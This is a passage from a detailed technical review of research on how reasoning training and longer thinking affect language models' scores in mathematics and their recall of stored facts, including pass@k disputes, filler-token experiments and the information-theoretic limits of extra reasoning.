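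Training accounted for a larger share of the gain on GPQA Diamond than on either mathematics test, possibly because 3.7 Sonnet contained more scientific knowledge than 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic called 3.7 Sonnet an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord's "training" column would include the effect of any change in pre-training. Ord points out that the true effect of reinforcement learning would then be even smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion that most of the gain comes from longer answers.

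The straight line is also an approximation, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Ord notes that on Mock AIME, where the data come close to one of these limits, fitting a straight line accounts for some of the gap between the effects of length and training. But he reports that the effect of training stays well below the effect of length whichever S-shaped curve he fits instead.

A more serious problem is that his two parts add up only because of the order in which he takes them. These are the MATH level 5 scores relative to 3.5 Sonnet:

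| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0 | not measured |
| After reasoning training | +6 | +34 |

Ord adds the training first (down the first column) and then the length (across the bottom row), which gives 6 points for training and 28 for length. The order could equally be reversed, by first making the untrained model write answers 30 times as long (across the top row) and then adding the training. If the untrained model gained 5 points from the extra length, the same 34-point total would split into 5 for length and 29 for training, nearly reversing the conclusion. Under that assumption, 23 of the 34 points require both changes together and can't be credited to either alone.

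Ord's split would hold in either order only if the untrained model also gained 28 points from longer answers, which is unlikely. According to Epoch AI, models like the original GPT-4 improve with better prompts, but the returns fall off sharply as their reasoning gets longer. In OpenAI's o1 results, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond by only about 5.5 points, whereas o1's single-answer score was 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o's. Voting isn't the same as writing one long answer, but in this case a large amount of extra compute did little for a model without reasoning training.

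Ord himself says that training teaches the model to use longer traces productively. His figures show what share of the points gained a user has to pay for again with every question, which on MATH and Mock AIME is the great majority. They don't measure how well a model would do with long answers and no reasoning training.

### Whether training adds solutions or makes existing ones likelier

If training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write, the original model (called the base model) should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the hardest tests. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of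 attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
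| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem from outside the training set on a single attempt, but the share of these problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Another trained version of this model was given many attempts at the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. It solved 19 problems, while the base model solved the same 19 and four more.

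Yue and colleagues conclude that a base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, raised scores at every number of attempts. The small model can learn new methods or facts from those traces, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains only on its own.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They gave credit only when the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. On this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 results are better evidence because those problems appeared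 after the base model's training data ended.

But guessing can't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, so guessing helps little. They also read the base model's solutions to AIME problems it rarely got right. In five of six clear cases, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

What counts as valid reasoning is open to argument, though. The paper presents the answer about the four items as correct reasoning, but it contains two arithmetic errors. The model totaled the ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later wrote 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the answer is still 73. A strict judge would reject this solution, though its method is sound.

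Minerva is the most relevant test in this dispute for science because it includes many physics problems. Yue and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of it than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Wen and colleagues saw no improvement on Minerva from reinforcement learning, even with their stricter score. They attributed this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. If they are right, training on physics problems might well give a different result. But these experiments give no reason to expect that training on mathematics alone lets a model solve a wider range of physics problems.

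Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but attribute the drop to excessive training. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model produces, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. On Minerva and an olympiad test, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

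Similarly, in the table above, most of the pass@1 gain on the untrained problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

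That last result qualifies the claim that a model learns nothing from a group of failures. Chen and colleagues used a version of the algorithm that makes wrong attempts less likely even when the group contains no right one. This leaves more probability for other approaches, one of which may work. It would help much less with a melting point the model doesn't know, since ruling out a few wrong values leaves hundreds of others.

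They also developed a training method that focuses on unsolved problems. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four of their tests, but by no more than 0.4 points on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. This shows that the decline is avoidable in one small model, but it isn't much evidence of new abilities. In another small experiment, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so even ordinary training doesn't always cause a decline.

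Average scores can hide gains and losses that offset each other. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore tracked individual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each in their main comparisons. After reinforcement learning, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions it had missed before and missed 175 it had solved before, out of about 3,400. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, on tests covering logic, code, science problems and SimpleQA. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost only 23 questions each and gained 8 and 16 respectively. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model may solve a very hard question in one set of attempts and miss it in the next.

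Reliability improved far more. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, one model's single-attempt success rate rose from 12% to 96%, although both it and its base model solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts.

The two sides are partly arguing about what "new" means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach, even though it hasn't learned a new kind of step.

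The same arithmetic may explain why reasoning-heavy items gain more than recall-heavy ones. Raising accuracy per step from 70% to 95% adds 25 points on a one-step question and about 61 points on a five-step question (from 17% to 77%). This assumes training improves every kind of step equally. If it improves calculation more than fact retrieval, the difference is larger.

It is less clear whether training also teaches models to combine steps in new ways, and what they learn to combine seems to depend heavily on the examples in their training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these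 didn't reliably carry over to problems combining them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for one trained on single problems.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, and from models much smaller than the leading ones. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limits of reinforcement learning, the improvement it brings on a single attempt is very useful in science. A programmer can run 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests, but a chemist would have to try 256 candidate synthesis routes in the laboratory. A model that gets the route right the first time is therefore far more useful to the chemist than one that only includes it among 256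 candidates.

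## How thinking brings out facts a model already stores

Extra thinking often helps on recall-heavy questions. Models store many facts that they fail to produce when they have to answer immediately, and writing a reasoning trace first helps them recall some of these facts.

### Switching thinking on for simple questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a closed-book test built from templates. They chose four templates whose answers are hard to guess: who wrote a work, who is married to a person, which company makes a product and which record label represents an artist. The models answered each question up to 100 times in each mode.

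Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests. With one answer per question, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The scores with thinking leave out 25 and 39 questions respectively. The gap often widened with more attempts, and thinking nearly doubled pass@k in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

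Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the base model caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. However, they compared a model before and after training, rather than with thinking on and off. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, 100 attempts without it should have produced most of the facts that thinking did.

To summarise the whole curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues take the relative gain at each k and average these gains, giving each a weight of k:

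$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\,g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}, \qquad g_k = \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1.$$

Here $A_k$ is pass@k with thinking on, and $B_k$ is pass@k with thinking off. If thinking raised pass@k from 20% to 30% at every k, Ω would be 50%. Values of k above 50 get three quarters of the weight, and single-answer accuracy (pass@1) gets 0.02%. Ω therefore measures which facts a model can reach in many tries, and barely depends on how often a single answer is right.

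Weaker models had a higher Ω. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that these models have more stored facts they can't recall directly, but the models' low starting scores could also explain it.

At least 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified don't need to be broken into steps, and thinking clearly helped on those. Its benefit is therefore not limited to multi-step questions. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that questions labelled as complex gained more than simple ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the data were consistent with no gain on the complex questions. However, fewer than 100 questions were labelled as complex, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

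Thinking still improves recall less than it improves mathematics. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested the same models on both. They switched thinking off by forcing the model to leave its thinking section empty. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and MATH contains competition problems. Each cell shows the score with thinking off, then on.

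| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, thinking removed 74% of the errors on MATH, 27% on TriviaQA and 8% on Natural Questions. Olmo gained about 14 points on both MATH and TriviaQA, which removed half of its errors on MATH but under a quarter on TriviaQA. These figures probably understate the benefit in mathematics, because a model with an empty thinking section can still write its working in the visible answer. That would explain how the two smaller models scored 66% and 72% on MATH without thinking.

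Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by a further 0.8 points on average but lowered MATH scores for three of the four models tested. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models trained to reason about mathematics and code don't yet reason as well as they could when recalling facts.

### Facts that models store but can't produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models already store the facts that thinking brings out. (The study shares two authors with the toggle comparisons.) They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. With thinking switched off, they showed the model the passage up to the point where each fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

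The standard for knowing the fact was stricter, because the model had to answer four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By these definitions, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. With thinking on, they failed on 11–12%. In models with a built-in thinking mode, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it didn't appear to store.

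This is good evidence that thinking mostly retrieves facts a model already stores, though the passage in the storage test may let a model infer a fact it doesn't store. The strongest models also missed only about 40 to 110 facts on that test, so their recovery rates for those facts are imprecise.

Thinking helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Many specialist scientific facts are obscure in this sense, so thinking may help models recall them too. But a model may never have stored a value that appears in only a couple of journal articles, and a Wikipedia test can't measure how often that happens.

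A hint much shorter than a passage can also show that a model failed to recall a fact it stores. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by giving a model the first token of the right answer and counting how many errors disappear. It suggests using extra search or sampling on that token when the model is unsure of it.

*Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) provides some direct evidence from chemistry. It measures how often models reproduce molecular property values from standard data sets to three figures. On the data sets that models commonly retrieve, hit rates generally rose with the number of reasoning tokens, though it is unclear why. Claude Opus 5 matched more than half the values in FreeSolv and ESOL, two collections of measurements of how molecules behave in water, while writing 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than the other models. A strong model may therefore gain less from a long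 reasoning trace on facts it can already recall.

### Extra computation without content

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it starts its answer. Each token it writes before the answer adds another pass through those layers, and later tokens can use the results. Reasoning text could therefore help even if its words were irrelevant. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect a computational buffer.

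Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. It got 26.2% of SimpleQA Verified right, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% of EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. With its own traces, the model got about 28% and 57%, so the meaningless text produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy.

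Some of that gain could come from ON/OFF bias, because the model was in thinking mode when it read the filler. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tested the same mode with the phrase written only once. The repeated version did consistently better, and the two differed only in length, so the extra computation must account for part of the gain.

The benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens on SimpleQA Verified and declined from 4,096 onwards, so longer traces can help less even when they contain no mistakes. Filler of any length did worse on Ω than real thinking. Since Ω mostly reflects results over many attempts, the content of a trace may matter more for facts that a model rarely produces than for those it can already recall easily.

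One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, wrote a plan for a web search it couldn't run, and correctly answered 2018. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single phrase led to a wrong answer. A single one-year correction could be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

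Other experiments with filler have had mixed results. *Think Fast* (2026) added 10 to 1,000 counting numbers to the prompts of leading models with reasoning off and found no overall effect across its benchmarks. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models somewhat.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler did help several open models on tasks such as recalling a number and adding another to it. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on a task about the positions of letters but didn't improve on addition. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. That fits the buffer explanation, because a model that processes text from left to right can't use filler that comes before the question to work out the answer.

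Gekhman and colleagues put filler where Gemini normally writes its reasoning, while *Think Fast* put it in the user's message. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. The buffer result for recall comes from only one model, so other models may not be able to use empty tokens this way.

### Related facts in the trace

In reasoning traces on simple questions, models tend to list candidate answers, describe a search or mention facts about the same topic. They rarely derive the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier for the model to retrieve, much as thinking about one concept helps people remember related ones. They call this factual priming.

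To isolate the effect of the recalled facts, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each reasoning trace. They removed any that repeated the question or linked it to either the right answer or the model's original answer. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash the question again, with thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt. In another version, they left thinking on and replaced the trace with the list of facts.

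Both versions did much better than controls that used meaningless text of about the same length. The short list recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, the version with thinking turned on matched full reasoning while using far less text.

The list might give away the answer. The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in some other context, so Gekhman and colleagues also tried removing every fact that mentioned it. The benefit shrank but stayed well above the control. The remaining facts could still give the answer away, because a model may write down facts after it has found the answer, and such facts can point to the answer without naming it.

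When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the first nine names from that list. When filler replaced those names, it gave the seventh king. Listing the kings can help, but this example doesn't test recall alone, because finding the tenth king also involves counting.

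### When the recalled facts are false

A model that writes its own hints can also write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap could come from hard questions, which would produce more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces from the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

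That evidence is weaker than it looks. The cut-off allowed questions with as few as ten clean traces. Success rates based on so few traces are noisy, and the noise flattens a fitted line even if false facts make no difference. The model may also have started with a wrong approach that led to both the false fact and the wrong answer. Planting false facts in otherwise good traces would better test whether they cause errors.

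Keeping only the reasoning traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are simulated, and checking each fact requires a search tool, which a user could instead use to look up the answer. The finding is more useful for training, where Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding models for traces with correct facts.

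### Training a model to recall

Developers can also reward a model for answering factual questions correctly, as Ma and Hewitt did with gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference answer exactly, 0.5 if it contained the reference along with other words, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for ignoring the required format. They scored the results by exact match and by a looser measure, in which another model extracts one answer from the response and that answer counts as correct if it contains the reference.

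| Test | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Most of the improvement in exact match came from wording. Before training, the model answered 60.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly but matched the reference's wording on only 36.5%, a gap of 23.6 points. After training, the gap was 6.4 points. This narrowing accounts for 17.2 of the 27.1 points gained in exact match. The remaining 9.9 points reflect more right answers and are the better estimate of how much recall improved.

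The model also improved on tests it hadn't trained on, but the gains were small, and on SimpleQA the rise in the looser measure wasn't statistically significant. The model also may not have learned to reason better about facts. Its reasoning traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in them. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" almost immediately.

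Training can improve recall without a reasoning trace. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly. They removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. Another model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, so exact wording should matter less than in Ma and Hewitt's exact-match scores. When the reward required an exact match instead, the gains shrank to between 1 and 4 points.

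The models could already produce most of these facts before training if given enough attempts. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions the model had got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples were right, but only 6–13% of those where none were. With 256 attempts, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. In this respect, training for recall resembled training for mathematics. By contrast, in the comparisons that switched thinking on and off, thinking brought out facts that 100 direct attempts had missed, though those tests used other models and questions.

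The most useful training questions were those the models seemed unable to answer. Yang and colleagues found that training only on questions the models got wrong in all 128 samples still produced 83% of the full gain, while training only on questions the models already answered reliably produced 31%. Over many rounds, the models occasionally answer some of the questions they had always missed, and training then reinforces those correct answers.

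That requires the right answer to appear at least occasionally. On SimpleQA, where the models began at 4–5%, training brought no meaningful improvement.

### Finding facts through a hierarchy

Some facts belong to a hierarchy that a model can search step by step. In the ICD-9-CM system of medical codes, for example, 57.95 means "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A model that can't recall this directly may reach it by recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reasoning-trained models have learned to search their stored knowledge this way.

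Researchers compared eight pairs of models, each with a conventional and a reasoning-trained version, on medical codes, patent codes and PopQA, a set of questions about people and things. They prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step freely, or to work through the relevant hierarchy. On medical codes, the conventional DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when it answered directly, and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When both were prompted to work through the hierarchy, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%, so V3 must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

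However, the medical test is multiple choice, so a model doesn't have to remember the exact code. If it recalls that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder, it can rule out options about other organs. Part of the gain then comes from inference based on a more general fact. The results for the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 fit this explanation. They differ by 27 points on medical codes but hardly at all on PopQA, which has no such hierarchy. But some other pairs differed on PopQA, by up to 13 points.

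Released models differ in more than their reasoning training, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-8B. They trained it on PopQA questions that it got wrong and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large sample of web text. They then tested it on questions about different kinds of relation, whose subject and answer often appeared together. The model had failed each of these three times before the training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on them from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary training on the correct answers raised it to 1%. The training questions couldn't have supplied the facts needed for the test, so the model must have become better at retrieving facts from its earlier training, or perhaps at guessing them.

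The improvement depended on training the model on its own fresh attempts. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained it on its latest correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, it reached 9.6%, statistically indistinguishable from full reinforcement learning. Training it on a single fixed batch of correct answers gave 2.4%. Yang and colleagues found that penalties for wrong answers mattered more, so the two groups disagree about which part of the training produces the improvement.

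Reasoning training helped more when the model had to recall a longer path. Zhang and colleagues gave models two patent codes and asked for the closest category that contains both. When the path between the codes had only two links, V3 reproduced it more accurately than the reasoning-trained R1, scoring 0.865 out of 1 to R1's 0.725. R1 scored higher from four links onwards, leading by 0.107 at six. Each length had just 20 questions, so the crossover point is uncertain. Each link is a stored fact, and recalling six of them in order is much like working through a six-step calculation.

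## Why still longer thinking adds few facts

A few hundred tokens of thinking can help a model recall many facts that it misses when it answers at once, but several thousand more tokens usually add very few. Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning-trained models more and more time to think about closed-book factual questions. Accuracy soon levelled off for most models, and the share of wrong answers kept rising for several.

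### Fourteen models with more time

The experiment used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble search engine queries. It also used FRAMES, which has 824 questions that often require several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The prompt told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues dropped it for those two.

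o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold between its lowest and highest effort settings, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from thinking nearly three times as long. In the small open models that the experimenters kept going with "Wait", accuracy moved up and down without a trend. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b did gain 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but high effort added nothing, even though they wrote more than twice as much.

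Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved consistently. On SimpleQA, both gained over 6 points as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but neither gained more at 2,048. Much of the improvement came from having enough tokens to finish reasoning. One FRAMES question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

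### Most of the gain comes early

Despite these plateaus, most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested improved when thinking was turned on, as in the other toggle comparisons, where thinking clearly improved recall. The table shows their SimpleQA results without thinking and with a modest amount of it (about 190 to 620 tokens on average). The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates they report.

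| Model | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 55% → 44% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 3% → 37% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 58% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 40% → 28% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 19% → 67% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 47% → 64% | 8% → 9% |

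GPT-5 shows both effects. Zhao and colleagues also compute an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions a model answers. GPT-5's F-score rose from 28% without thinking to 53% with about 480 tokens of thinking, then stayed near 52% with ten times as many. Any help that extra computation and related facts in a trace give to recall seems to come in the first few hundred tokens. The facts still missing after that are either hard for the model to retrieve or not stored in it.

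Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 instead gained by answering more often, while staying about as reliable when they answered. Some of Gemini's extra correct answers may be ones it could have given without thinking if it had attempted more questions. The two Qwen3 models, which got under 5% right with or without thinking, probably stored too few of these facts for thinking to matter.

### Why wrong answers increase

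Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the hallucination rate on SimpleQA by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The models were attempting more questions rather than losing facts they could recall before. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort, as were over 85% on each of the other two tests.

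By contrast, Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points with more reasoning effort. But the model declined to answer in 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, and answered correctly in only 6.9%. Whether the hallucination rate rose or fell, longer thinking mostly changed how often the models attempted an answer.

Zhao and colleagues looked at traces from gpt-oss-20b to see how this happens. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered a few years and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005, then wrote that it remembered a CV and a list on the society's website that supported that year, and eventually answered 2005. The correct year was 1993. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That makes sense because the model predicts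 each token from the text before it, so a guess it has already written several times influences the next sentence.

They also report that the wrong answer first appears 45.7% of the way through a trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, and they interpret this as a sign of earlier commitment. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so 17.2% of a high-effort trace is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a low-effort one.

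Sampling separate answers, unlike thinking longer, made models more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over 15 sampled answers, hallucinations fell in all five models they tested, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. This is probably because wrong guesses are spread over many answers, so "I don't know" often wins the vote. Accuracy barely changed, except for a 4-point gain on SimpleQA for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More test-time compute therefore doesn't have to increase hallucinations, though neither method helped models recall many more facts.

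### A limit set by what the model stores

Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain why accuracy stops rising. They consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from anything else it has learned, such as a stranger's birthday. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T_k$ the record of $k$ rounds of querying it, and $\hat R$ the final answer. Then

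$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T_k\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat p\mid c).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one thing contains about another. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates. The model produces its trace from the question and its weights alone, so the trace can't contain more information about the right answer than the weights do, and the final answer can't contain more than the trace.

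A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are $m$ equally likely answers and the weights hold $s$ bits about the right one (the last term above), then

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; 1-\frac{s+1}{\log_2 m}.$$

Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If the weights contain 2 bits about it, the error rate is at least 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The number of rounds $k$ doesn't appear in the formula, so this minimum is the same after a hundred tokens as after a hundred thousand.

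Actual error rates can be well above this minimum. If the 2 bits narrow 1,024 candidates to 256, the model's best guess is wrong 99.6% of the time. If the model has instead learned one in five such facts completely and nothing about the others, it also averages 2 bits per fact but gets about 80% wrong.

The same formula shows why it matters how often a model answers. In this example, the model can be right on at most 30% of questions. If it answers 40% of all questions, at least 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, and if it answers 90%, at least 60% do. Models have been observed to answer more often when they think longer, but the theory doesn't predict this.

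The bound is only a maximum, and a model's accuracy can level off far below it, so levelling off doesn't prove that the model has used everything it stores. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, even leading models with thinking on failed to recall some of the facts they stored. A model that keeps returning to 2005 isn't searching the rest of its memory, and a better search method might find more.

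### Missing information and missing computation

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited when the model has too little information about the answer, and compute-limited when it has enough but hasn't yet extracted or combined it. More thinking can help only with compute-limited questions.

They tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each of which describes something obscure through several clues. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not improve even when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and hallucinations rose by over 10 percentage points.

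The contrast is large, but a model with a search tool can use extra compute to search more as well as to think longer. Part of the 11.8-point gain therefore probably came from new documents, not from longer thinking about the same evidence. Longer thinking can add little even when a model can look up documents. *RAR²* (2025), a system that looks up medical literature while it reasons, improved by at most about 2% with more rounds of thinking.

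The effect of extra compute is easier to see on tasks whose prompts supply every fact. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems of increasing size, each in two equivalent wordings. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. At size 1,024, answers to the two wordings agreed in only 78.0% of pairs at low effort, while results at medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to that size. At size 2,048, even high effort fell to 65.0% on one of the wordings. More thinking thus let the model handle larger problems before it failed, but did not extend its range in the same way on trivia.

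### Scientific facts that follow from other facts

Many scientific facts can be partly inferred from related ones. Suppose a model's training data lacks the boiling point of heptane, but the model has stored those of hexane (69 °C) and octane (126 °C), which have one fewer and one more carbon atom. Their midpoint is 97.5 °C, and the true value is about 98 °C. If the model had to choose among 1,024 whole-degree values and this trend left five plausible ones, it would have 7.7 of the 10 bits needed to identify the answer.

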